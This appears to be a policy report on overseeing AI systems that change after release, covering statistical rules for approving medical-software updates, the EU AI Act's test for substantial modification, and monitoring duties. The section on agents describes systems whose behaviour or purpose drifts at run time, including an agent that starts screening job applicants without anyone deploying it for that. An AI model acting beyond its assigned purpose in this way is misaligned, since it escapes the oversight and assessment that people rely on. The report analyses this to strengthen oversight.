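The researchers acknowledge that this was not an independent validation. The developers kept the test patients out of the training data, but they already had version 1's results on them when they tested the update. The patients entered the original registries and trials between 2005 and 2018, at two American centres, and 86% of them were White. The comparison can't show how either version performs on today's patients and scanners.

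The danger grows each time the same test set is reused. Suppose IMVARIA had built ten candidate updates, all exactly as good as version 1, and had tested each on the same 83 patients with the disease. The interval in the table implies a standard error of about 2.6 points. If the candidates' errors were independent, the highest-scoring of the ten would beat version 1 by about four points on average, slightly more than version 2 did. IMVARIA reports a single change that it had specified in advance, so there is no sign that this happened.

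Testing each update on fresh patients would avoid the problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose approval rules that test updates only on data collected while the device is in use. Machine-learning competitions face a similar problem because entrants submit many models to be scored on the same hidden data, and researchers have developed methods that allow such reuse. Feng and colleagues point out that these methods can't evaluate an update that uses an input nobody had measured. Fibresolve avoided this difficulty only because its trial happened to have recorded the new input, forced vital capacity, for 271 of the 300 patients. If the new input had been a recently discovered blood marker, the old patients' data could not have been used to test the update.

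### How small losses add up

In drug development, a new drug often has to show only that it isn't much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared with the one before it, treatment can get worse at every step even though every trial succeeds. Statisticians call this *bio-creep*. Feng and colleagues, then biostatisticians at the University of Washington, examined whether bio-creep could happen to medical software under the FDA's 2019 proposal, which had no specific rule for approving updates. They thought the risk was greater for software because makers can change it quickly and easily.

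They start by defining an acceptable update. Let f be the current version and f′ the proposed one. Let m₁, m₂ and so on be the measures that matter, such as sensitivity and specificity, with higher scores being better. Each measure k has a margin εₖ, the largest loss the regulator will accept. Then f′ is an acceptable update to f if:

- mₖ(f′) ≥ mₖ(f) − εₖ for every measure k, and
- mₖ(f′) > mₖ(f) for at least one measure k.

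So the new version may be slightly worse on some measures, but it has to be better on at least one. This is stricter than the comparison in Fibresolve's plan, which didn't require any improvement. Version 2 would probably have failed a statistical test of this definition, because IMVARIA couldn't show with confidence that it was better on either measure.

Even this stricter definition doesn't prevent bio-creep. If B is an acceptable update to A, and C is an acceptable update to B, it doesn't follow that C is an acceptable update to A.

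Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a maker whose updates alternate between two trades. Say the margin is 5 points on both sensitivity and specificity. The first update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity. The second does the reverse. Each one is well within the margin and improves something, so each is an acceptable update to the version before it. But every pair of updates costs 1.25 points on both measures. For a sepsis alarm that starts at 90% on each:

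| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 90% |
| 1 | 87.5% | 91.25% |
| 2 | 88.75% | 88.75% |
| 10 | 83.75% | 83.75% |
| 20 | 77.5% | 77.5% |

After 20 updates, the alarm has lost 12.5 percentage points on both measures. It now misses 22.5% of sepsis cases, up from 10%, even though no single update broke the rule.

Comparing each update with the original version would have caught this at the second update, because the rule requires an improvement and that update is worse than the original on both measures. If the rule had only a margin, the first six updates would pass even against the original, and the seventh would fail.

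A maker might cause any of this unintentionally by simplifying the model, dropping an input that hospitals find expensive to collect, or repeatedly fitting the model too closely to its training data. Hospitals may not notice. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists readily detect changes that affect safety, but the FDA disagreed. Carey reports the agency's view that when software flags something on a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell whether the alarm is true or false without a biopsy.

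A device can also get worse because a bad update passes its test by chance. A test at the usual 5% significance level will pass up to one in twenty updates that it should reject. If a maker tries 20 such updates and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 64%.

### Which earlier version should an update have to match?

Feng and colleagues compared several policies for approving updates automatically. The two simplest ones to write into a plan are:

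- **Reset**, which tests each update against the version in use;
- **Baseline**, which tests each update against the original version.

Neither limits the number of mistakes over a long series of updates, so the researchers designed two policies that do. Both treat an approval as bad if the new version is not an acceptable update to *every* version approved before it. Each policy therefore requires an update to pass a comparison with all of those versions, starting with the oldest and stopping at the first failure.

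The first of these policies, **BAC** (for "bad approval count"), limits the expected number of bad approvals in any time window of a chosen length. Every test carries some risk of a wrong approval, and the policy sets these risks so that their sum within the window never exceeds the limit. In the simulations the limit was 0.2 bad approvals in about 15 rounds of updates. If the policy spread that evenly, it would test each new proposal at a level of a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset. A test stops counting toward the limit once it is far enough in the past. Otherwise, the policy would eventually use up all the risk it was allowed and approve almost nothing.

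The second, **BABR** ("bad approval and benchmark ratios"), allows a maker more bad approvals as its device improves. When an approved version proves better than the last "benchmark" version, it becomes the new benchmark, and more bad approvals are allowed. The policy limits the expected number of bad approvals relative to one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. Feng and colleagues chose to count new benchmarks rather than all approvals because a maker could inflate the number of approvals by switching back and forth between two versions, each an acceptable update to the other.

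They simulated these policies 50 times in each of several situations, with a 5-point margin on sensitivity and specificity. They also included two extremes, a device that never changes and one whose maker releases every update untested. The table gives sensitivity, and specificity followed much the same pattern.

| Policy | Proposals get gradually worse (at the end) | Proposals improve, then alternately decline and recover (at the end) | Retraining on more and more data (average over time) | Every proposal is much better (average over time) |
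|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Reset | 71.5% | 80.1% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Baseline | 77.9% | 74.9% | 84.5% | 77.9% |
| BAC | 77.8% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.3% |
| BABR | 77.7% | 79.9% | 82.5% | 75.7% |
| Release everything | Not reported | 71.1% | 92.2% | 79.0% |

The first column shows the bio-creep scenario, with the alternating trades from the example. Under Reset, the maker released about nine updates and lost about seven points on both measures. The other policies approved roughly one update and lost about one point.

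The second column shows Baseline's weakness. Baseline compares each update with the original version, so once a device has improved a lot, an update can easily pass even if it loses most of that improvement. Baseline approved more than 40 updates in this scenario, many of them bad.

The retrained sepsis models that Afdideh and colleagues tested show the same effect. Their system always compares a new version's sensitivity with that of the first version, which was 72.3%. When one retraining cut sensitivity from 81% to 70%, the system therefore recorded a loss of only about two points. This still exceeded the 1.5-point limit, so the system sent that version to clinicians for review.

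BAC and BABR avoided both problems, but they approved good updates more slowly than the simpler policies did, which lowered average sensitivity by up to about two points compared with Reset. Reset did slightly better than both in every scenario except the first. Refusing all updates did worst in the other three, although the 57.4% comes from an extreme case in which the original model had learned from only 20 patients. The value of the extra protection from BAC and BABR depends on how likely a maker is to propose a long run of slightly worse updates, which a simulation can't determine.

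The FDA recommends comparing each update with both the original device and the latest version, which amounts to using Baseline and Reset together. This would stop the decline in the worked example, but it only keeps the device from falling below its starting level, so later gains could still be lost. Suppose an alarm starts at 80% on both measures and several good updates bring it to 90%. The same alternating trades could then take it most of the way back to 80%, because each version would be close to the last one and better than the first. BAC and BABR would prevent this because they also compare each update with the 90% version.

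A maker could get much of this benefit from a simpler rule: also compare each update with the best version so far. With several measures, there may be no single best version, which is one reason to check against all earlier versions. That check would require the maker to keep every old version working and collect enough new data to run each one again.

### When the patients change

The mathematical guarantee for BAC and BABR holds only if future data resemble the data used in the tests, but conditions in hospitals soon change.

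A change in conditions is harmless if it affects every version of a device about equally. An alarm may be less accurate in winter, for example, but a worse version will still look worse. Feng and colleagues simulated this with scores that rose and fell together, and BAC still made only about one wrong approval in 50 runs. For populations that vary in this way, they also suggest statistical tests that combine results from separate periods without assuming the periods are alike.

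The guarantee fails when the ranking of the versions changes. The researchers simulated updates that were worse than the current version on average but had their good and bad periods at different times. An update could look better for a while, pass its tests and take over just as its bad period began. BAC approved about one such update in most runs. At the end, the updated device's sensitivity was 63%, compared with 77% for one that had never changed. Averaged over the whole run, the gap was smaller, with 68.7% for the updated device and 71.2% for the unchanged one.

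With a sepsis alarm, this could happen if a maker retrained the model during an epidemic. The new version might be better on the epidemic's patients, pass every comparison, and then be worse than the old one when the wards return to normal. It would be hard to say whether approving it was a mistake, since another wave could make it the better version again. Feng and colleagues advise makers to check that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. But a changing population is also one of the main reasons to update a device.

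The policies also need reliable new data, including each patient's true diagnosis. A sepsis alarm can make this data less reliable. If it prompts staff to treat a patient early and the patient never develops sepsis, a useful warning may look like a false alarm in the record.

In *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, Feng (2020) tried to deal with changing populations directly. Her method runs a family of approval policies, some of which approve new versions quickly and others slowly, and gives more weight to those whose past choices led to fewer errors. It can also have the device decline to make a prediction, for a fixed penalty set in advance. In her simulations and tests on real data, the method approved good updates quickly when conditions were stable. When drops in performance were common, it approved updates more cautiously and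 the device abstained more often.

A guarantee is possible because the device can abstain. If the population changes by no more than a known amount from one period to the next, the device's average loss stays below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a small margin. In the worst case, the device stops giving answers. That might be tolerable for a sepsis alarm, because staff would rely on their own judgement again, but the maker and the FDA would have to agree on how bad a missing answer is compared with a wrong one. They would also need a limit on how fast the population can change, and nobody knows that limit before an event such as a pandemic.

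The method would also fit poorly into a change control plan. It can blend the predictions of several versions and adjust the blend as results come in, so the maker may have no single new version to test, label and announce.

In their earlier paper, Feng and colleagues suggest a less automatic approach. They accept that BAC and BABR can't control errors forever without holding back many good updates, so they propose that experts examine the device thoroughly every couple of years, with the maker using an automatic policy to release updates in between. A full review would limit how long small losses could build up, and reviewers could notice a change in the patient population that the policy's tests had missed. An obvious time for the FDA to do a full review is when a maker applies to make a change outside its plan, but the agency doesn't intend to do so.

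## When does a change make a new system under the EU AI Act?

Under the EU AI Act, a high-risk system counts as new after a "substantial modification" and then needs a new conformity assessment. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act or changes its intended purpose. Planned changes don't count, even if the software later makes them by itself. These rules don't apply yet, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, and the first of them now start in December 2027.

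The Act uses two lists to define which AI systems are high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education and law enforcement. Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk under this list. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and toys. AI that is itself a product covered by these laws, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the product needs an assessment by an outside body. A hospital's sepsis alarm would normally be high-risk under Annex I.

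### The definition, clause by clause

The definition is in Article 3(23), which the 2026 amendments did not change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, gives the current wording.

The change has to come after the system's "placing on the market or putting into service", which roughly means its first supply or first use in the EU. This can be hard to apply because companies often test new versions on live users. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), written by Daniel Schnurr for the Brussels think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), gives the example of an A/B test, in which the provider sends some users' requests to the new version and compares the results. A regulator could see this as developing the next version or as deploying a modified system. In the second case, the provider might need a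 new assessment before running the test. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. For high-risk systems, separate rules allow such tests with a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved.

The change must also be one "not foreseen or planned in the initial conformity assessment". On this wording, a change that the provider planned but left out of the assessment, such as retraining the model each spring, still counts as unforeseen.

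An unforeseen change is substantial if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The Act doesn't require the effect to be negative, so retraining that makes a hiring tool more accurate arguably affects its compliance with the accuracy requirement. A strict reader could therefore demand a new assessment after almost any retraining. CERRE suggests looking instead for new functions that bring new or greater risks, and for significant changes in performance, bias, robustness or interpretability.

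An unforeseen change is also substantial if it alters the intended purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed". CERRE would presume this when a system moves from one use listed in Annex III to another. It finds the Act unclear about cases where a system's use widens within one listed category.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

Article 43(4) requires a high-risk system to go through a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if nobody intends to supply the modified version to anyone else. A company that rebuilds a hiring tool purely for its own use is therefore not exempt. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes the modified system as a new AI system.

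The same article makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider "pre-determined" them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A sepsis alarm that adjusts itself every night could therefore keep learning for years after a single assessment. CERRE adds that such a system would have to stay within the limits set in the original risk assessment, because changes beyond them could create new risks.

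The Act has two overlapping exemptions. One covers changes to any system that were "foreseen or planned" in its assessment, and the other covers "pre-determined" changes to systems that learn. The Act doesn't specify whether the two phrasings differ in meaning. In ordinary English, "pre-determined" is stricter, since a provider can foresee that a model will change without having determined how.

The provider often decides alone whether a change makes a new system. For every area in Annex III except biometrics, Article 43(2) requires "internal control", an assessment by the provider without an outside body. The vendor of a hiring tool therefore writes the list of planned changes, assesses the tool, and later decides whether a change was on the list. National authorities can demand the documentation, but unlike the FDA, which approves predetermined change control plans, they don't approve the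 list in advance.

### How a customer becomes the provider

The company that changes a system is often a customer of the one that built it. Under Article 25, a deployer, distributor, importer or other third party takes on the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk;
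- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

The original company then stops being the provider of "that specific AI system", but it must help the new provider. Under the amended article, this help includes technical documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, also allows fines for breaching these duties. The original provider can avoid them by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE asks where such a statement has to appear and whether the provider must back it with technical safeguards.

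As CERRE reads the Act, a customer that modifies a system has no direct duty to tell the company that built it. The builder could therefore keep sending updates to a system it is no longer responsible for and has never tested in its modified form.

The rule on intended purpose can apply even when nobody has changed the software. In one of CERRE's examples, a company builds a tool that filters applicants' CVs by sending them to a general-purpose chatbot with a prepared prompt. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it uses the chatbot to screen applicants.

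In a second, harder example, an employer gives all its staff a general-purpose assistant. HR staff use it to summarise CVs, and some begin using it to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. Nobody decided to install recruitment software. If a small amount of such use triggers Article 25, many ordinary employers will become providers of high-risk systems. If only extensive use does, a company could end up ranking applicants by AI without anyone having assessed the system for that purpose.

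### The older test in EU product law

EU product law had to decide when a rebuilt product is a new product long before it dealt with AI. The European Commission gives the general test in its "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, most recently in 2022. As CERRE summarises it, a modified product counts as new if:

- its original performance, purpose or type has changed in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee;
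- the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased;
- someone makes the product available or, where the relevant law covers this, puts it into service.

Software updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they don't affect compliance. When a product does need a new assessment, the manufacturer doesn't have to repeat tests on parts the change didn't affect. Reassessment under the AI Act would be less daunting if regulators applied the same principle, but it is much harder to tell which abilities of a retrained model are unaffected than which parts of a crane are.

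The Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of products with digital elements, and the Machinery Regulation, which will apply from January 2027, have their own definitions of "substantial modification".

| | What the change must do | How it treats foreseen changes |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Guide (guidance, not binding) | Alter performance, purpose or type, and bring a different hazard or a higher risk | Exempt if the initial risk assessment foresaw them |
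| Machinery Regulation | Create a new hazard or increase a risk, so that the machine needs new protective measures | Exempt if the manufacturer foresaw or planned them |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Affect compliance with the essential security requirements, or alter the intended purpose | No exemption in the definition, but draft guidance asks whether the risks were anticipated |
| AI Act | Affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alter the intended purpose | Exempt if the initial conformity assessment foresaw or planned them |

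The AI Act's wording is stricter than the Blue Guide's in one respect, because it doesn't require an increase in risk. An unforeseen update that made a system safer would not create a new product under the Blue Guide, because it would fail the second condition, but it might still create a new system under the AI Act.

CERRE recommends the method used for the Cyber Resilience Act as a model. The Commission's draft guidance on that law lists factors to consider, such as whether an update enables new kinds of attack, and gives examples of updates that do and don't count. *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* announces practical guidance for manufacturers, so the draft's wording may be out of date. The draft's thresholds would be of limited use for AI anyway, because they concern only security.

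The AI Act's test will mostly not apply to AI in machines. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, where product law governs and only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by August 2028. The amendments list the AI Act articles that these requirements must reflect, and the list does not include Article 43. A factory robot that learns in use would then fall under the machinery test, which counts a change only if it creates a hazard or increases a risk.

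### The recruitment tool

CERRE gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool to screen job applications. The vendor has assessed the tool only for ranking candidates for entry-level retail jobs against a set profile. The retailer's HR department then reconfigures it to evaluate existing employees for promotion as well. The department feeds in performance reviews and attendance records, which the vendor never used to train or validate the model, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos and recommends whether to hire them.

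If the first assessment didn't anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. Annex III lists promotion as a separate use, and both the new data and the video feature could alter the tool's performance and risks. The retailer would become the provider and would itself need to assess the tool.

CERRE then describes four smaller changes and leaves all of them open. The Act's wording offers arguments on both sides.

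| Change | Who makes it | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the tool for every job the company advertises | Retailer | The vendor assessed it only for entry-level retail jobs | It still ranks outside applicants, with the same data and functions |
| Retraining it regularly on the last 12 months of applications | Retailer | Performance may shift between demographic groups | The data are of the same kind, and the vendor may have planned for this |
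| Changing the scoring weights and lowering the shortlist cut-off | Retailer | Different people reach the shortlist | The vendor supplied these settings for customers to use |
| Replacing the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one | Vendor | Accuracy changes significantly | The first assessment may have covered model upgrades |

The wider range of jobs looks like a substantial change on a literal reading, since a profile for shop assistants is little help in judging who would make a good accountant. But the Act defines the intended purpose as the use that the *provider* specifies, so the retailer could argue that it has only used the tool outside its instructions and hasn't modified it. Such use would breach the retailer's duty under Article 26 but would not make it a provider.

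For retraining and for the settings, the answer depends on how thorough the vendor's first assessment was. Suppose the vendor planned for yearly retraining and set a maximum gap between the shortlisting rates of men and women. A retrained model would be a foreseen change only if it stayed within that limit. Similarly, a new cut-off would be a foreseen change if the vendor had tested the whole range that includes it, but not if it had tested only the default. The cut-off can make a big difference, as it did for the Epic sepsis alarm.

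The new underlying model is the hardest of the four to plan for, because the vendor can't determine how a model that doesn't exist yet will behave. At most, the vendor can commit to tests that any new model must pass, which is how the FDA's plans work. The vendor also relies on its supplier to report when the model has changed. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, so that contract would be an obvious place to require notice.

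### A permitted update in a hospital

In CERRE's hospital example, four AI systems from different vendors pass information to one another:

- a risk score estimates each patient's chance of death or major complications before an operation;
- an anaesthesia adviser suggests doses during the operation and is more cautious with patients whose risk score is high;
- a ward alarm watches patients afterwards, with tighter alert thresholds for those at high risk and looser ones for those at low risk, so that staff get fewer unnecessary alerts;
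- a bed planner uses the ward alarm's output to help allocate beds and decide on discharges.

Each system has passed its own conformity assessment. The vendor of the risk score now recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The vendor had declared this kind of update in advance, so the change is probably not a substantial modification.

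Suppose the old version rated an 80-year-old woman high-risk and the new one, more accurately, puts her in a lower class. The ward alarm now gives her looser thresholds. Its vendor tuned those thresholds when that class contained a different mix of patients, so the alarm may sound too late for her. An improvement to another company's product has made the ward alarm less safe, and the bed planner, which relies on the alarm, may suggest sending her home too early.

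This case is hard to fit into Article 3(23) because the change to the risk score was planned, and the ward alarm's performance changed without anyone changing the alarm. One could treat the four systems as a single AI system with one risk profile, but then the hospital might be its provider, and nobody has assessed the combination. CERRE doesn't say who should be responsible and asks for guidance.

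The Act's other duties help somewhat. Providers have to monitor their systems in use under Article 72, and a hospital that has reason to think a system presents a risk must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities. These duties apply only after someone has noticed a problem. The vendor of the risk score could prevent some of the harm by telling hospitals, before each update, how many patients it expects to change risk class. The vendor of the ward alarm could then retest its thresholds.

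### How much can a provider plan for?

The case for reading "foreseen" and "pre-determined" broadly is mostly practical. Developers update AI systems constantly, and if each update risks a new assessment, some will put off improvements, including ones that reduce bias or fix faults. CERRE argues that routine updates should generally stay outside the regime because providers already have to monitor their systems. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series, and they have an interest in fewer reassessments, though the paper states that its views are the author's own.) A very narrow reading would also defeat the exception for systems that learn, because nobody can list in advance exactly what such a system will learn.

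One argument for a narrow reading is that the assessment is meant to provide evidence about the system the provider examined, and that evidence becomes weaker as the system changes. The wording of Article 43(4) also gives some support. It refers to pre-determined changes to the system "and its performance", which suggests that the provider has to say what performance to expect, not just that the model will be retrained.

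Providers also have a reason to describe their systems broadly, so that the exemption covers more later changes. A vendor that describes its tool as ranking "candidates for any role", with "periodic retraining and model upgrades", can expect fewer reassessments than one that describes a tool for entry-level retail jobs. CERRE calls the scope of the first assessment a strategic choice because it affects how the burden of later reassessment falls on the vendor and its customers. In principle, a vendor that claims more has to prove more at the start. This requirement discourages broad claims much less under internal control, where the vendor checks its own evidence, than when an outside body checks it.

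Updates that each fit the provider's plan could still add up to a problem, as in the bio-creep example, where small permitted losses accumulated. The definition of substantial modification refers to "a change", which encourages providers to judge each update separately. As a backstop, CERRE proposes periodic checks on whether a series of minor updates has added up to a substantial modification, though it warns that these would add to the compliance burden.

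The Act already has a similar backstop for systems that an outside body certifies. Under Article 44, their certificates last at most four years for Annex III systems and five for Annex I systems, and the provider can extend them only after a reassessment. Hiring tools, like most Annex III systems, don't get a certificate because their providers do the assessment themselves, so the backstop would be new for them.

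### Agents that change without a release

An AI agent plans a task, uses tools such as email or databases, and carries out many steps with little human involvement. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that the AI Act does not define the term but clearly covers agents. The Act's definition of an AI system includes software that adapts after deployment, and they take this to cover an agent that accumulates memories or adjusts to feedback. The behaviour of such an agent can drift while it runs, without a new version or any decision to change it. Lawyers can disagree about whether this drift counts as a modification.

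One view is that memory is part of the system, so a shift in behaviour that comes from memory is a change to the system like any other. If the first assessment didn't foresee the shift and it affects compliance, the agent needs a new assessment. But the procedure seems to assume that a change happens at a definite time, as with a planned release, which the provider can delay until the assessment is done. An agent that grows a little less careful each week has no obvious date on which it became a new system, and by the time anyone notices, it has been in use for some time without the new assessment.

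The opposing view is that nobody has modified the agent, because its provider built it to adapt. On this view, the question should be whether the agent met the requirements on robustness and human oversight in the first place. This avoids having to find the date on which it became a new system, but the first assessment would have to cover everything the agent might become.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. If they are right, providers can't lawfully sell such agents for high-risk uses once the duties apply, whether or not the drift counts as a modification. That seems sensible, but it covers only drift that can't be traced. A provider that logs every memory its agent stores can trace the drift and still not know how much of it makes a new system. Nannini and colleagues report that, as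 of April 2026, the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises much of the Act, had issued no guidance on agents or on behaviour that changes at run time.

CERRE raises the related problem of an agent whose *purpose* drifts. A general-purpose agent with access to a company's systems might start screening job applicants as one step in a broader task, although nobody deployed it for recruitment. Article 25 refers to someone who modifies the intended purpose, and in this case there may be no such person. The agent may also never have had a conformity assessment, which would leave no baseline for measuring the change.

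Draft guidelines that the Commission published in May 2026 may supply a baseline in some cases. According to *EU AI Act News* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses will count as intending those uses. A general-purpose agent sold on those terms would be high-risk from the start and would need an assessment. But a provider can presumably avoid this by excluding recruitment in its documentation. If the agent then screens applicants anyway, the problem CERRE describes returns.

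These disputes lead to a more basic argument that the Act has to say when a changed system is still the same one. If a substantial modification creates a new system, regulators need a test of identity to determine which assessment is still valid, who the provider is and what later changes should be compared with. For a locked alarm, the version number and some test results are usually enough to identify the system. But an agent may have a separate memory for each of a thousand customers, and one customer's copy may have changed a lot while the others have hardly changed. The Act doesn't say whether the "system" is the shared software or each customer's copy.

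A precise test would also have drawbacks. CERRE warns that rigid criteria could quickly become outdated as the technology changes, and prefers general criteria with lists of examples. Its proposed list of relevant changes extends well beyond the model to new tools, revised system prompts, altered safety filters and changes in how people supervise the system. Such a list would help a provider that is about to make a change more than one whose agent has changed by itself.

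### When the rules start to apply

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards were late and many national authorities weren't ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Mayer Brown.

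Under the amended Article 111, the high-risk rules will apply to systems already on the market before those dates only after "significant changes in their designs". Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their designs haven't changed. According to the preamble, a company can keep selling units of the same "type and model" as long as the design stays unchanged.

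The exemption introduces a second test of when a system is still the same, worded differently from the one in Article 3(23). It refers to the design and doesn't mention performance or purpose. A hiring agent released in November 2027 could learn from its users for years, and its provider could argue that the design had never changed. The exemption also gives providers a reason to keep old designs even when a redesign would be safer.

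The Commission does not appear to have published its guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE described them as forthcoming. Mayer Brown's summary from the end of July covers guidance on high-risk classification, general-purpose models and transparency, but not on substantial modification. Until the guidelines appear, a provider preparing its first assessment has to guess how specific its list of planned changes needs to be.

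### Medical devices

Under the amendments, the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery, but medical devices remain in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk rules apply in full. For a sepsis alarm that needs an outside assessment under device law, those rules start to apply on 2 August 2028. The assessor checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the usual device procedure.

The Commission can still relax some of these requirements. Under the new Article 2(13), it must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law and the other laws in Section A already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it can limit the matching parts of the Act. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, so the Commission could change the rule in Article 25 on who becomes the provider, but not the requirement in Article 43 for a new assessment after a substantial modification.

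The maker of the sepsis alarm will probably have to apply two tests to every update, one under device law and one under the AI Act. EU device regulators already have guidance on which software changes are "significant", with examples and a flowchart, and CERRE suggests that the AI Office learn from it. Retraining that doesn't change the alarm's function or design might count as minor under device law but still affect its accuracy enough to make it a new system under the AI Act, unless the maker had included the retraining in the first assessment.

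## What must be monitored once a system is in use?

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must collect data on its performance throughout its use, correct or withdraw it if it stops meeting the requirements, and report serious incidents. American rules for medical devices rely mainly on reports of harm and malfunctions. Both approaches depend on someone noticing that a system has got worse, which is difficult when the decline is gradual.

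The EU's monitoring and reporting duties probably won't cover any systems until December 2027, when Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, starts to apply. The July 2026 amendments postponed that article but didn't change the start date for incident reporting, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives as 2 August 2026.

### Logs and feedback loops

Article 12 requires every high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. According to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, the logs must help identify situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification, and must support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. A log that recorded only breakdowns would therefore not be enough.

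The Act lists specific log entries only for remote biometric identification. These include the times of each use and the people who verified a match. Other providers decide for themselves what to log. For medical AI, *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* (Khan and Saeed, 2026) suggests recording model versions, inputs, outputs, times, users' actions and overrides, and adverse events. The version number would not be enough for an agent that stores memories, because the agent can change while its version stays the same. European standards bodies are writing a standard that covers logging, but Nannini and colleagues report that it was still a working draft in early 2026.

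Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If a hiring tool drifts over two years and its provider keeps logs for only six months, the provider will still have the technical documentation but will have no logs from the first 18 months of the drift.

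Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce the risk of feedback loops "as far as possible" and to take measures against any that remain. Suppose a hiring tool underrates applicants who have taken a career break. Few of them reach the shortlist, so few get hired, and the tool's new data contain hardly any examples of such people doing well. The next round of learning then lowers their scores further. The provider could add some applicants to the shortlist at random, so that the new data include people the tool would have rejected.

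A locked tool can have the same problem if its vendor retrains it every spring on customers' hiring decisions, though the loop then runs once a year instead of continuously. It isn't clear whether such a tool "continues to learn" as the article uses the phrase.

### The monitoring plan

Under Article 72, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can judge whether the system still meets the high-risk requirements. Waiting for complaints would not be enough. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems. Such analysis might have revealed the problem in CERRE's hospital example, where an update to a risk score made another vendor's ward alarm less safe.

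Much of the data will have to come from deployers. They must monitor the system according to its instructions and inform the provider where relevant, but Article 72 does not expressly give the provider a right to a hospital's patient records. A provider that needs confirmed diagnoses to check its alarm would be wise to include access to them in its contracts.

The provider describes its monitoring in a plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The AI Act originally required the Commission to adopt a binding template for the plan and a list of required elements by 2 February 2026. Under the 2026 amendments, the Commission must instead publish guidance, including a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* prints the old and new wording together. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European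 Union calls the template voluntary and says that providers will have more flexibility to fit the monitoring to their organisation.

Providers still need a plan, and some flexibility makes sense because a hiring tool and a sepsis alarm need different measures. But each provider can now propose its own measures, whereas a binding list could have set a common minimum, such as how often a provider must compare the current system with the one it originally assessed.

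Makers of medical devices can add the AI Act's elements to the monitoring plan they already have under device law. The Commission must incorporate the Act's Articles 72 and 73 into the rules for machinery, so a factory robot will still need monitoring.

### Corrections and incident reports

If a provider has reason to think that its system no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 requires the provider to immediately bring the system back into compliance, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The provider must also tell the deployers where applicable. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the causes and inform the authorities.

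The obvious way to fix a problem in an adaptive system is often another update. But the test for a substantial modification can also apply to improvements, so on a literal reading an urgent, unforeseen repair could require a new conformity assessment. A provider can reduce this problem by including likely repairs, such as a return to an earlier version, among the changes it plans at the first assessment.

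Article 73 requires the provider to report "serious incidents". The report is due as soon as the provider establishes that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely, and the Act also sets outer limits:

| What happened | Latest date for the report, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |
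| A death | 10 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a "widespread infringement" | 2 days |

The harm can be indirect, so the definition could cover a death that followed a missed warning. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate. During the investigation, it must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later search for the cause. This rule works poorly for systems that learn continuously. An alarm that adjusts itself every night will have changed several times before anyone starts investigating, and the rule doesn't cover those earlier changes. To preserve the evidence, the provider would have to save a copy of each night's version.

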